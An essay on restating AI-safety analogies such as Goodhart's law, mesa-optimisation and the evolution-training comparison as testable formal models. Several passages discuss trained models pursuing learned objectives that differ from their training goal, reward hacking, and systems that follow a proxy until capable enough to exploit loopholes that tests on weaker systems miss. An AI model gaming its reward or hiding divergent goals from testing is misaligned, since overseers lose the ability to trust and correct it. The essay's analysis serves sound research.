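# Turning analogies in AI safety into testable formal models

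## Goodhart's law, mesa-optimisation and the demand for testable versions

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Mesa-optimisation occurs when a machine-learning model produced by one optimisation process is itself an optimiser, possibly with a different objective. Both ideas matter in AI safety because developers train AI systems on numbers that only stand in for what they want. Both also entered the field informally. Goodhart's law began as an economist's remark about the money supply, and mesa-optimisation was introduced with a comparison between training and biological evolution. Researchers have since tried to restate such ideas as explicit models, with defined quantities and predictions that a measurement could contradict.

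The h-index, a number that universities use to rank scientists, shows what the informal version of Goodhart's law leaves out. The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed it in 2005 as the largest number h such that h of a scientist's papers have at least h citations each. Committees consult it when they hire, promote and fund, so scientists have a reason to raise it. Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, ranked the 1,000 most cited researchers in each of four fields by h-index and by scientific awards. They measured how well the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. In physics, tau stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010 but had fallen to 0.00 by 2019.

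Anyone who believes Goodhart's law will find this unsurprising, but nobody in 2005 could have used it to predict that the correlation in physics would not decline for five years and would then vanish over the next nine, or that the average correlation across all four fields would fall only from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019. The law is hard to refute because it fits all of these outcomes equally well.

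It is unclear whether the law explains the decline. Koltun and Hafner connect the decline with changes in authorship. Among highly cited physicists, the mean number of co-authors per paper rose from 121 in 2004 to 952 in 2019, and every co-author gets full credit for every citation. Leaving out the people with the longest author lists did not remove the decline, so giant collaborations are only the extreme end of a wider change. A variant of the index that divides citations among co-authors held its correlation with awards (0.28 in 1989, 0.32 in 2019). This result fits both explanations, because dividing the credit corrects for long author lists, and because few committees used the variant, so hardly anyone had a reason to try to raise it. The correlations therefore cannot show whether scientists added co-authors because committees were using the index or because large experiments need large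 teams.

### Where the two ideas came from

In the early 1970s many central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Money can be counted in several ways, depending on which bank deposits one includes, and each central bank tended to pick the count, or monetary aggregate, whose past relation to national income looked most stable. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the breakdowns seemed worst for exactly the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets. He recalls this in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted unsigned but that is evidently his. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that any observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He says he meant this as a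 humorous throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The observation was stronger evidence than the joke suggests because it compared targeted aggregates with untargeted ones. The oil shock and inflation of 1973–74 disturbed both groups, so a difference between them points to targeting as the cause. Andersen found a similar contrast across a range of developed economies in 1985, according to *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper. The h-index study has no comparison group.

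Even so, the contrast does not establish the cause. The banks had picked the aggregates with the best record, which is always partly luck, so those aggregates would probably have done somewhat worse later even if nobody had reacted to the policy. Goodhart points to incentives. People whose behaviour is being controlled adjust it to meet the target, and officials who have announced a target want to claim success and may overlook manipulation. The remark in Sydney applies to all these mechanisms, although they call for different remedies.

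The familiar wording came two decades later, after the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin restated the law in 1996. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern took it up in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version applies to any measure and drops Goodhart's qualifier "tend to". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that nobody had formally set out the law or closely related ideas, and that people have interpreted the term so broadly that it may have become ambiguous. They distinguish at least four mechanisms that share the name. Goodhart himself later worked on a formal model. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, analyse a prediction rule that someone fits to honest data and then applies to people who can alter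 their recorded characteristics at a known cost, and derive the size of the resulting bias.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term "mesa-optimisation" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, using "mesa" (below) as the opposite of "meta" (above). Training is a search through possible settings of a model for those that score well by some criterion. In their terms, the procedure that does the searching is the base optimiser, and its criterion is the base objective. The resulting model may itself work by searching, for instance through possible plans, for whatever scores well by a criterion represented inside it. Such a model is a mesa-optimiser, and its inner criterion is its mesa-objective. No programmer writes the mesa-objective down, but training favours whichever one happens to produce good scores on the training tasks.

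Hubinger and colleagues use a maze as their toy example. A program earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the program may navigate competently to a red object instead of a door. Hubinger and colleagues ask when trained models will be optimisers and what objectives those optimisers will have. They stated in 2019 that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers and that nobody knew whether future ones would. Unlike Goodhart's law, which began with observations and no definitions, mesa-optimisation was carefully defined when almost nothing had been observed.

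### The machinery of training

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In an example from Hanada's *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the model takes a colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels, represented as a list of 30,000 numbers, and must output 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat. A loss function measures how wrong the answers are as a single number, and training means tuning the parameters to make that number small. The usual method, gradient descent, computes how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, shifts all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Developers then check the model on test data kept out of training, since a model can score perfectly on its training data by memorising them. Low loss on the training data is therefore already a proxy for what the developers want,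 which is good answers on new data.

In reinforcement learning, the model acts in an environment, and a reward function assigns a number to what happens. The model is not given a list of right answers. A policy gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a response. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the expected return, which is the average total reward the policy collects, often with later rewards given less weight.

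The reward function for chess is easy to write, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so developers learn one from human judgements. They ask raters which of two responses is better and train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred response a higher score. Developers commonly assume that raters prefer response A to response B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score, and choose the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The score is a proxy, the quantity that developers make the system optimise. The true objective is what they want, and the discrepancy is the difference between the two.

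Best-of-n sampling also optimises against a reward model, but without further training. A program draws n responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. Increasing n increases the optimisation pressure, or how hard the proxy is optimised. Setting n = 1 is the same as ordinary sampling. At n = 1,000 the returned response has an extreme score, which may be because it is excellent or because the reward model greatly overrates it.

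To compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, researchers need a common scale for how far a policy has moved from its starting point, and they mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy π and a starting policy π₀ it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. Suppose the starting policy gives two answers equal probability and the trained one gives the first answer 90 per cent. The divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Exchange the two policies and it comes to 0.51, so KL divergence is not strictly a distance, although people treat it as one. For best-of-n sampling it is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000. In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy close to where it began.

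### From analogy to test

An analogy is an inference that something true of a familiar case, the source, also holds for a less familiar one, the target, because the two are alike in stated respects. For example, a monetary aggregate and a reward model each tracked something desirable before anyone tried to control or optimise it. The monetary aggregate then stopped being a reliable measure, so one infers that the reward model will fail under optimisation too. A formal encoding restates an analogy in defined quantities and assumptions from which one can derive consequences. A testable claim is a consequence that specifies a measurable quantity and a result that would count against the claim.

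A precise encoding can still miss the point, so it also needs fidelity, which is how far it keeps what made the informal idea important. For example, a natural reading of "ceased to be good" is that a measure no longer correlates with the goal among the highest-scoring options. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that when the goal and the discrepancy between measure and goal both follow normal distributions, and the goal varies more, this correlation falls to zero as selection becomes stricter, while the goal itself keeps rising without limit. They call this the benign case, because the measure has "ceased to be good" under that reading, but optimising it does not cause the damage that people feared.

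Turning an analogy into a test takes five steps. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) go through the first four in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*.

1. *Pick one claim.* They ask whether the proxy still correlates with the goal among the options that score highest on the proxy.
2. *Define its quantities.* Every option has a true score G and a measured score M, and the discrepancy is ξ = M − G. Optimisation pressure is the fraction of options that a chooser keeps, say the top half or the top 1 per cent.
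3. *State the assumptions.* In the main results the discrepancy is independent of the goal, and each follows a specified probability distribution.
4. *Derive a consequence.* The answer turns on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how often it takes very large values. Suppose M and G correlate at 0.99 over all options. If both goal and discrepancy are normal, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's approximation implies that one can narrow the choice to roughly one option in fifty billion before the correlation gives out. If large discrepancies are much more common, as under a power law, their rule of thumb puts the limit at the top 14 per cent, and stricter selection can make the goal worse.
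5. *Measure it.* Somebody has to estimate the tail in a real system and see whether the correlation fails where the model puts the failure. Majka and El-Mhamdi still list the study of such tails in real applications as future work.

The h-index example did not settle when a measure fails. The fourth step makes this possible to work out if we know the tail, and the answer differs by a factor of billions between two proxies that look equally good at the start.

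The first difficulty in formalising Goodhart's law arises at step one, because the saying covers several different cases. A correlation may fade, or progress towards a goal may stop or reverse, and the cause may be luck in selection or people gaming the target. A result about one case need not hold for the others.

Mesa-optimisation passes that step but has difficulty with the second. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal structure rather than its behaviour, so a tester needs an agreed way to recognise search in a network's parameters. Researchers disagree about what should count as search.

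Several kinds of evidence bear on whether an encoding is right. Conceptual argument can show that an idea is coherent and expose an unnoticed assumption, but it cannot establish how often the phenomenon occurs. A theorem establishes that a consequence follows from its assumptions, but leaves open whether any real system satisfies them. When experimenters write the true objective themselves, they can increase the optimisation pressure and measure how far the proxy diverges from the objective, but this artificial set-up may differ from real training in the respect that matters. Examining the internals of a small trained network can establish that training produced a search process in that network, which proves that this can happen but provides little evidence about larger models. Observation of frontier systems, the most capable models of their time, can show that a behaviour occurs in systems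 people actually use. However, nobody has the true objective for these systems in a form that a program could score, and much of their internal computation has not been interpreted, so the same behaviour often has several possible explanations.

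## What an analogy gives and what a formal model costs

In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because they attracted the "electrical fluid" he studied in the laboratory. He listed twelve properties that the fluid shared with lightning, including the colour of the light, the crooked path and the power to melt metals. Since the two agreed wherever he could compare them, he thought they probably agreed here too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives this as an example of a persuasive analogical argument. Franklin also asked for an experiment and named the observation that would settle the matter, which most people who draw analogies about AI don't do.

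In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set out arguments by analogy as a table, with one column for the source and one for the target. Properties that both have form the positive analogy, properties that only one has form the negative analogy, and properties of the source that nobody has yet checked in the target form the neutral analogy. In Franklin's analogy between electricity and lightning, attraction to points was part of the neutral analogy until someone tested it with a rod.

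The number of similarities is a poor measure of an analogy's strength, because it depends on how finely one divides the properties and which ones the person making the argument chooses to list. John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance adds some probability to the conclusion unless we know it to be irrelevant, but some similarities are worthless as evidence. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", among swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but this gives us no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

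Hesse therefore required more than a long list of similarities. The two cases must share observable properties, the shared properties must be causally connected with the property one wants to infer, and the target must not lack anything essential to how the source works. For example, physicists once modelled heat as a flowing fluid, and on Hesse's view they had to give up the analogy when they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. Her conditions are somewhat too strict. Franklin knew of no causal connection between his twelve properties and the thirteenth, and mathematicians use analogies that involve no causes.

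The psychologist Dedre Gentner, in *Analogy* (2025), defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements resemble each other. Her 1983 structure-mapping theory rates an analogy by its systematicity, meaning how large and interconnected a system of relations carries over, so a shared chain of causes counts for more than a shared colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample from astronomy. The existence of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is freezing, so it matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold makes life less likely, so the analogy with present-day Mars is the weaker argument despite the closer match.

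Paul Bartha, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, proposes two tests that avoid this problem. The source must have a clear connection between the known similarities and the property one wants to infer, and there must be no known obstacle to the same connection in the target. In his geometric example, the square has the largest area among rectangles with a given perimeter, which suggests that the cube has the largest volume among boxes with a given surface area. Bartha would start from a proof of the first result. For a rectangle with side lengths a and b, one such proof uses the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2, which becomes an equality only when a = b. The perimeter fixes the right-hand side, so the area ab is largest for a square.

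A similar inequality says that the geometric mean of three numbers is never larger than their ordinary mean. In a box with sides a, b and c, the three numbers can be the face areas ab, bc and ca. Their product is (abc)², the square of the volume, and the surface area fixes their sum. The volume is therefore largest when the three areas are equal, which makes the box a cube. The guess was good because the key step in the two-dimensional proof also works in three dimensions.

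An analogical argument that passes Bartha's tests shows that a hypothesis is worth investigating, but not how probable it is. In the Bayesian account of evidence, an observation confirms a hypothesis if learning it raises the hypothesis's probability. Someone who lists the similarities between two things usually knew them already, and so learns nothing new from the list. An analogy can affect how much credence a hypothesis deserves at the outset, but further support has to come from observation.

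### Evolution and training

The analogy between evolution and training has been central to discussions of mesa-optimisation. Natural selection spreads genes according to inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, counting copies in the relatives it helps. Selection produced humans, who can search for ways to get what they want. But they mostly want things like food, sex and friendship, and many use contraception. By analogy, training for low loss might produce a mesa-optimiser with a different objective.

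Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on AI alignment theory, uses the analogy to support a stronger claim. He guesses that an AI system's abilities will at some point increase sharply, and that its good behaviour will then be too shallow to carry over.

| Evolution of humans | Training a model | Does the correspondence hold? |
|---|---|---|
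| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Holds in outline, since both improve a score in small steps without foresight. Fails in detail: selection acts on random mutations, while gradient descent computes a useful direction for every parameter. |
| Inclusive fitness | Loss | Holds in part, since each determines which changes last. Fails in that nobody chose fitness, while developers choose the loss and can change it. |
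| Genome | Weights (most of a network's parameters) | Mostly fails. A genome guides the growth of a brain that then has to learn, while the weights already contain what the model has learned. |
| A brain that plans | A model that searches internally | Unknown for most trained models. |
| Human desires | Learned goals | Unknown. People have desires, but a trained model may have nothing that deserves the name of a goal. |
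| Move from ancestral to modern surroundings | Move from training to deployment | Disputed. |
| Contraception | Competent pursuit of the wrong objective | This is the similarity that the argument infers. |

The analogy does well by Gentner's standard because a whole system of relations seems to carry over, in which an outer search produces an inner searcher with a different objective. But the inner searcher and its goals are still in the neutral analogy, so much of the system is conjecture on the AI side.

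Bartha's first test requires explaining why human desires diverged from fitness, and there are at least two explanations. One is that our ancestors could not observe their own fitness, which depends on events generations later. Selection therefore spread genes for wanting nearby things that usually accompanied fitness, such as sweet food, and these desires stayed the same when the surroundings changed. This explanation carries over well to AI because it doesn't depend on genomes, and it fits the program that learned to reach red things instead of doors.

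The other explanation is that selection had no way of giving people a desire for inclusive fitness. Nobody had that concept until the twentieth century, and genes cannot pass on what a parent has learned, so selection could hardly have attached a desire to it. This explanation applies poorly to AI, because gradient descent changes the same weights that store a model's knowledge, and a language model may learn from its training text what its developers want. Both explanations may be true of humans. The analogy supports the worry about AI only to the extent that the first explanation would have been enough without the second, and we cannot determine that from a single evolutionary history.

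Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, has criticised the analogy in several essays. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett (2024) quotes his objection to the row about ancestral and modern surroundings. Pope argues that each person learns throughout life from reward and prediction errors, so ancestral and modern humans are the results of separate training runs, not of one run that finished in the ancestral environment before people entered the modern one. Two runs on different data can be expected to produce different behaviour, so the difference tells us little about what one trained model will do when its inputs change.

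Pope also denies that human history supports the leap Soares expects. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he attributes the rapid growth of human abilities to culture. For most of evolutionary history, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Once people could teach each other, knowledge accumulated over generations far faster than genetic change allowed. AI training already keeps what the model learns from one step to the next, so preventing such losses offers no comparable gain.

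Defenders reply that the genome still resembles a model's weights in how fixed it is. Developers largely fix the weights before release, and later prompting or fine-tuning (a short further round of training) changes the model's behaviour less deeply. Genes are likewise the most fixed thing about a person, and they mostly reflect how our ancestors fared before agriculture. Defenders add that evolution is the only process we know of that has produced human-level intelligence from scratch, so it would be strange to ignore it just because the match is imperfect.

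I think Pope's objection changes what the human case is evidence for. If learning during a lifetime corresponds to training, then the brain's inborn rewards correspond to the reward function. A modern adult who eats too much sugar is then optimising a reward that used to track nutrition and no longer does. This is Goodhart's law, and it can happen without a learned objective that differs from the reward. The same facts about sugar and contraception can therefore support either idea, depending on which rows of the table one accepts.

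### Replacing a vague concept with an exact one

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the replacement of a vague concept by a more exact one "explication". A typical example is the move from "warm" to "warmer than" and then to a temperature in degrees. In 1950 Carnap listed four requirements for the new concept: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity (quoted in Dutilh Novaes and Reck, 2015, *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*). A concept is fruitful if it helps people state laws or connects with theories that already work.

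Carnap allowed the new concept to differ from the old one in places. Biologists, for example, stopped counting whales as fish because the narrower concept was more useful for biology. Making a concept exact can also separate two senses of one word, as Carnap's work on scientific confirmation did. A positive test may raise the probability of a rare disease from 1 to 20 per cent, which confirms the disease in the sense of making it more likely, but not in the sense of making it likely. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible rules about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains, the paradox arises because some of the rules concern one sense and the rest concern the other. Goodhart's law is similarly ambiguous, because the name covers several mechanisms.

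Peter Strawson, a philosopher of ordinary language, objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap answered that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary words, so we lose nothing when a clearer question replaces them. His answer works for Hempel's paradox but less well for a worry about AI, because that worry is about what will happen. An engineer who replaces it with a clearer question may still face the original danger.

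Dutilh Novaes and Reck see a general tension between similarity and fruitfulness. We learn little from a formal concept that matches the informal one exactly, so a fruitful one has to differ from it somewhere. They call this the paradox of adequate formalisation, but still think formalising is worthwhile as a tool for discovery. Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign case of Goodhart's law, in which only the correlation fails, is an example. Nobody would have noticed this case from the proverb, but the proverb's warning also doesn't apply to it.

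### Generality, realism and precision

The ecologist Richard Levins described a related difficulty in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). A complete model of an ecosystem would have hundreds of equations and more parameters than anyone could measure, and nobody could solve it or interpret the answer. Biologists therefore have to simplify, and Levins claimed that they cannot maximize generality (how many systems a model covers), realism (how well its assumptions match the actual causes) and precision (how exact its predictions are) at the same time.

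A fisheries model can be realistic and precise about one stock of fish while telling us little about other species. The classic equations for predators and prey give up realism instead. If x is the number of prey and y the number of predators, they are

dx/dt = ax − bxy and dy/dt = cxy − dy,

where a, b, c and d are constants. They apply to any pair of species and give exact numbers, but prey in this model never run short of food or space. Levins preferred to give up precision. He looked for rough conclusions, such as whether a quantity would rise or fall, and trusted them more when several models with different simplifications agreed.

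Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that the three need not conflict. Suppose we subtract a term ex² from the first equation to represent crowding among the prey. The old model is the special case in which e is zero, so the new one covers every system the old one did. It is also more realistic, and it still gives exact numbers once we know the constants. This refutes the claim that any gain in one must bring a loss in another. However, we now have to measure e. Jay Odenbaugh, another philosopher of biology, defends Levins by reading him as describing the limits of actual researchers, who have finite time, data and computing power.

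John Matthewson and Michael Weisberg argued in 2009 that one part of the trade-off is stricter than this. The more narrowly a model specifies its parameters, the fewer possible systems fit the description, so precision can reduce generality however much time the researcher has. The size of the reduction depends on how varied the systems are. Electrons are all alike, so physicists can describe them precisely and still cover every one. Trained AI models differ in size, training data and training method, which suggests that AI researchers are in a position closer to that of ecologists.

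El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model of Goodhart's law resembles the predator–prey equations. It applies to any proxy and gives numerical thresholds, but its main results assume that the discrepancy between proxy and goal is independent of the goal. A study of one small network is more like the fisheries model. The informal analogies apply to every case but make no exact predictions.

### The case for formalising first

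Agent foundations is the branch of AI safety that looks for exact accounts of concepts such as agent, goal and optimisation. Its central argument starts from Goodhart's law. A rough definition of what we want may be good enough under weak optimisation, but a system that optimises strongly will find cases where the definition differs from our intention. The definition therefore has to be right even in cases nobody has thought of.

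John Wentworth, in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), calls a definition that survives this pressure a "true name". One of his examples is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable tells us about another. Suppose we test whether a signal X reveals anything about a secret Y by checking their correlation. Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y = X². The correlation is zero, but anyone who sees X knows Y exactly. Their mutual information is about 0.92 bits, so this measure detects the leak. If the mutual information is zero, no calculation on X can predict Y better than guessing without X.

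This guarantee is much stronger than any that testing on examples could provide, but it covers only the variables in the definition. If the machine also leaks the secret through its power consumption, a proof about X doesn't protect against that leak. Somebody has to decide informally that X includes everything an observer could see, and strong optimisation would also tend to exploit any mistake in that decision.

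In 2018, MIRI described its aim as "deconfusion", meaning learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. *Embedded Agency*, a series of essays by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant on agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives an example. A program must take either $5 or $10, and it chooses by looking for proofs of what follows from each action. In standard logic, an if-statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. So if the program takes the $5, the statement "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true. A program that can reason about its own code may prove this statement, take the $5 because of the proof, and so make the statement true.

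Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the usual concept of a choice goes wrong when an agent can predict its own actions, and that people who rely on the concept will make mistakes they cannot see. They do not expect future AI systems to fail in the particular way the example describes. The example shows that an apparently harmless definition can fail in a very simple case, but not whether engineers need a correct definition to build a safe system. People built working bridges long before they had an exact theory of materials, so engineers may be able to build a safe system without one.

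Much therefore depends on whether engineers will be able to learn from failures. Some researchers expect smaller failures with the same cause to come before serious ones, so developers can notice and fix the cause. Supporters of the mathematical approach reply that a system may follow a good proxy until it becomes capable enough to find the loopholes, so tests on weaker systems would find nothing wrong. If they are right, we need a theory before the failure occurs. But a theory that describes only failures that no existing system exhibits will be very hard to check.

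### The case against analogies

Barnett objects to analogies because he thinks people mistake them for models. He collects ten from the debate about AI risk, including comparisons of AI to a superior alien species, an octopus, an engineered virus and nuclear weapons. Each gives the audience a detailed picture of how AI will behave, though the speaker often has no detailed model behind it.

Barnett also thinks that people choose their analogies to suit their conclusions. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, compared training an AI system with raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but still attack its owner as an adult. Barnett asks why she did not choose a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee example shows misalignment is possible, but sees no reason to think it shows misalignment is likely. Estimating a probability would require collecting all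 the relevant cases, including those that don't suit the conclusion, and working out how often things went wrong.

One reader replied that golden retrievers are the more selective choice, since people have domesticated very few species. Barnett answered that nobody has bred chimpanzees for good behaviour over many generations, whereas developers do select AI systems for it. Neither analogy passes Bartha's first test as it stands. To use the chimpanzee analogy, one would have to say what makes a hand-reared chimpanzee dangerous, such as inherited drives that upbringing does not remove, and then look for something comparable in a trained model. The argument would then be about the effects of training and would no longer depend on the chimpanzee.

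Several replies to Barnett's post defend analogies for other purposes. David Manheim points out that the AI systems in dispute do not exist yet, so there is no finished theory of them to use instead. Barnett bases his own forecast on what he calls a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, which Manheim regards as a roundabout form of reasoning by analogy. An open analogy at least lets a critic see what the speaker is assuming. Chris Leong argues that most people need something concrete, and suggests offering two rival analogies and explaining where AI falls between them. RobertM values analogies because they help people locate disagreements quickly.

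These replies are persuasive about the use of analogies for explanation and discovery, which Barnett mostly concedes, but less persuasive about their use as evidence. Manheim is right that extrapolation also assumes the future will resemble a familiar case, but a trend comes with measurements, and next year's measurements can contradict it. A comparison with chimpanzees can't be tested this way until someone adds a measurable prediction.

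### The case against formalising early

Other critics accept that AI safety needs better models but worry that researchers will settle on the wrong ones. Once a definition has a name and some theorems, later researchers can work on it for years without returning to the problem it was meant to capture. The technical vocabulary makes this easier, because a reader can take the technical term "reward" to mean something the AI wants.

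A precise analogy can misdirect research. In the nineteenth century, some physicists explained the lines in the spectra of glowing gases by treating atoms as tuning forks, and they searched for the frequency patterns that such vibrations would produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how this acoustical analogy guided research for years before quantum mechanics gave an entirely different explanation. Because the analogy was quite precise, physicists knew exactly which patterns to look for, and this directed them away from others. A search for goals inside neural networks could go wrong in the same way if networks store nothing that resembles a goal.

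This criticism applies most strongly to the hope of proving that an AI system will be beneficial. Somebody would first have to define "beneficial" mathematically, and no proof can show that the definition is right. The only way to check it is to have many capable people look for flaws and find none, but they could look for flaws in the AI system directly instead. The formal approach's one advantage is that a definition is far smaller than the system and so easier to inspect. But the proof may take a lot of work, and designing the system so that the proof is possible could make it less capable than its competitors.

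Exactness also helps people discover that they have formalised the wrong thing. The physicists could see that real spectra did not match their tuning-fork model. Critics of early formalisation have a stronger case when nobody compares the model with measurements, either because none are available or because the mathematics has become interesting for its own sake.

### What the trade-off predicts

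If Levins's trade-off applies to AI safety, claims that researchers can test more exactly should capture less of the original worry. The worry that a trained model will pursue a goal of its own, for example, covers many kinds of systems, including some that do not exist, and it matters because those systems might be capable enough to do serious harm. A more testable claim is that a program trained on mazes with red doors will go to a red object in at least half of a set of mazes with blue doors. Anyone with a computer can check this, but it applies to only one program, which could behave this way without searching for anything internally or being able to harm anyone.

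To test the prediction fairly, researchers have to list the conditions that make up the worry before they see any results. For mesa-optimisation, the conditions might be that the model searches internally, has an objective that differs from the base objective, keeps this objective in new situations, and is capable enough for the difference to matter. Researchers can then check how many of these conditions an experiment includes and how narrow a range of results its hypothesis allows. Without such a list, believers and sceptics alike can dismiss any result they dislike by saying the test missed the point.

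The prediction would fail if an encoding were exact and still captured most of the concern behind the analogy. For Goodhart's law, this would happen if researchers measured small models, derived a formula for how much optimisation pressure a proxy can bear, and correctly predicted where a much larger model in ordinary use would begin to do worse by the true objective. At the other extreme, Kovařík, van Merwijk and Mattsson argued in 2024 that any model capable of assessing some arguments for human extinction may be too complex to solve.

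A practical trade-off like this can ease over time. Better tools for examining networks would let researchers test claims about internal search that they can now only discuss, just as faster computers let ecologists solve equations that were out of reach in 1966. The weak link between today's exact tests and the original worry may therefore grow stronger. While it is weak, applying a precise result about a simple system to a more capable one requires a separate argument, which will usually be an analogy.

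## Ways to test a formal encoding

One version of Goodhart's law predicts that the true objective first rises and then falls as a system optimises the proxy. Suppose developers train a language model to write explanations, using a reward model that scores the information in an answer but not the time it takes to read. Let n be the number of sentences. If later sentences add less information than earlier ones, the proxy might be M = 12√n. If each sentence also takes one unit of time to read, the true objective is information minus reading time, or G = 12√n − n. G peaks at 36 when n = 36, returns to zero at n = 144 and is negative beyond that, while M keeps rising.

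The model's numbers are invented, but it is explicit enough to test in six ways. The first three tests check whether its definitions fit the idea, whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions, and whether it still follows without the most convenient assumptions. The other three need data and check whether the model predicts new cases, whether changing the supposed cause changes the effect, and whether the measurements capture what they are meant to.

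### Fidelity

To check whether a formal definition matches the original idea, people first agree on some cases the idea covers and some it does not, then see whether the definition sorts them correctly. For example, defining reward hacking as "scoring far above average" would wrongly include a chess program that simply plays well.

The definition of a rise and fall should include the overlong explanations and exclude Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign case, in which the goal keeps rising. It should also require a drop larger than the measurement error, because almost every noisy series contains a value below an earlier one.

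The claim is also unclear about which proxies it covers. If it must hold for every proxy, a perfect proxy refutes it, because optimising M then also optimises G. If it only has to hold for one, it is trivially true, since anyone can make up an example like the one above. A version worth testing has to specify a class of proxies, such as those that omit a steadily growing cost. The encoding fails this check if that class excludes the overlong explanations or includes the benign case.

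This check is only as good as its list of cases. A definition may classify every agreed case correctly and still misclassify the disputed ones, which are usually the ones people care about.

### Derivation

The derivation check tests whether the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions. A proxy that ignores a growing cost will not necessarily do harm eventually. If every sentence added two units of information however long the answer was, G would be 2n − n = n, and longer answers would always be better. With the diminishing returns in the example, the conclusion does follow, because the slope of G is 6/√n − 1, which is positive below 36 sentences and negative above. An error in this calculation, or a case that meets all the assumptions but in which G never falls, would count against the encoding.

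A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions as written. But Lean can't check whether those definitions match reality, for example whether reading really takes a fixed amount of effort per sentence. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* raises this objection to proposals for proving that an AI system is safe according to a model of the world, since somebody still has to show that the model is accurate.

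### Cheap proofs and faithful translations

Formalising proofs used to be slow. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, cites a 2005 estimate that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took a working week. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated proof, in written and Lean versions, that the equations for smooth fluid motion can break down. Cook guesses that a page of research takes twenty times as long to formalise as a textbook page, so people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise the 166-page paper. OpenAI took 17 hours. This compares human labour with computer time and depends on a guess, but the saving is still very large.

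In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many have Lean proofs. The average result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

If proofs are this easy to produce, the remaining difficulty may be fidelity. Autoformalisation is the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematical text into a formal language, and Lean cannot check whether the translation means the same as the original. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." One flawed translation omits the requirement that the set contain at least one point. This makes the statement false, because a function on an empty set has no maximum,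 and trying to prove it would reveal the mistake. Another reverses the order of "there is" and "for every", so that for every point y there need only be a point x where the function is at least as large as it is at y. This is trivially true because x can be y, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Attempting a proof can therefore expose a translation that is false, but not one that is too weak.

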